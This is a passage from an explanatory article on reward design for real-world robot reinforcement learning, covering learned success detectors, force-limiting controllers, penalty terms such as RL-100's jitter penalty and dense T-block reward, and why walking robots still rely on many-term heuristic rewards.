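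Better detectors may reduce such errors. *Robometer* found that the model from *RoboReward* (2026) often gave full marks when a robot handled the wrong object, and *RoboReward* reports that training on human verdicts still works better. But even flawed learned rewards can be very useful. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a learned measure of progress raised the success rate on four real-world tasks from about 30 to 90 per cent within 200 attempts.

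### Force, energy and smooth movement

Even a correct success signal doesn't measure how the robot succeeded. In *RL Token*, the arm learned to press on the Ethernet connector and wiggle it into the port, which none of the demonstrations showed. This was faster, but an arm that pressed hard enough to wear out the port would get the same reward.

Engineers deal with this partly outside the reward. HIL-SERL uses a low-level controller that makes the arm yield on contact and limits how far the arm's commanded position can get from its actual position. Human supervision is a weaker safeguard. *PAKT* lets a person take over by holding a button, but states that its smooth handover doesn't formally guarantee a limit on force.

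Some methods that train from a success signal still add penalties to the reward. HIL-SERL has a small penalty for opening or closing the gripper, to discourage unnecessary use. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robots on eight real tasks, including folding towels and juicing oranges. For all tasks but one, an operator pressed a key to signal success. Lei and colleagues also added a penalty for each time step and another for jittery actions. They report success in all 1,000 test attempts, compared with an average of 67.8 per cent for the better of their two imitation baselines.

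The exception was pushing a T-shaped block into a target pose, for which they wrote a dense reward:

$$h_t = \big(e^{-3e_t} - 1\big) + h_{\text{static}} - 5\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

Here $e_t$ is the error in the block's pose, and $h_{\text{static}}$ is −1 whenever the block hardly moves and 0 otherwise. Lei and colleagues say the task needs continuous, high-precision control. They chose a heuristic reward even though they had demonstrations for this task too.

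### Where heuristics are dispensable

The evidence for dropping heuristic rewards comes mostly from robot arms with grippers, on tasks with a recognisable end state, such as a plug in its socket. Either the robot occasionally succeeded at the start of training, or a person could demonstrate the task and take over when the robot went wrong. Under these conditions, learning aids such as distance and alignment terms appear unnecessary. Penalties that express requirements are still needed unless a controller or a constraint enforces those requirements.

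Learning to walk from scratch meets few of these conditions. A person can guide a gripper with a 3D mouse but can't easily correct a dozen leg joints 50 times a second. Walking also has no clear end point, and if success meant covering ten metres without falling, a robot could achieve it by hopping backwards. Bohlinger and Peters still used a 23-term reward for walking in 2026. Tachyon 3 did learn to stand up from limits alone, but standing up has a definite final pose.
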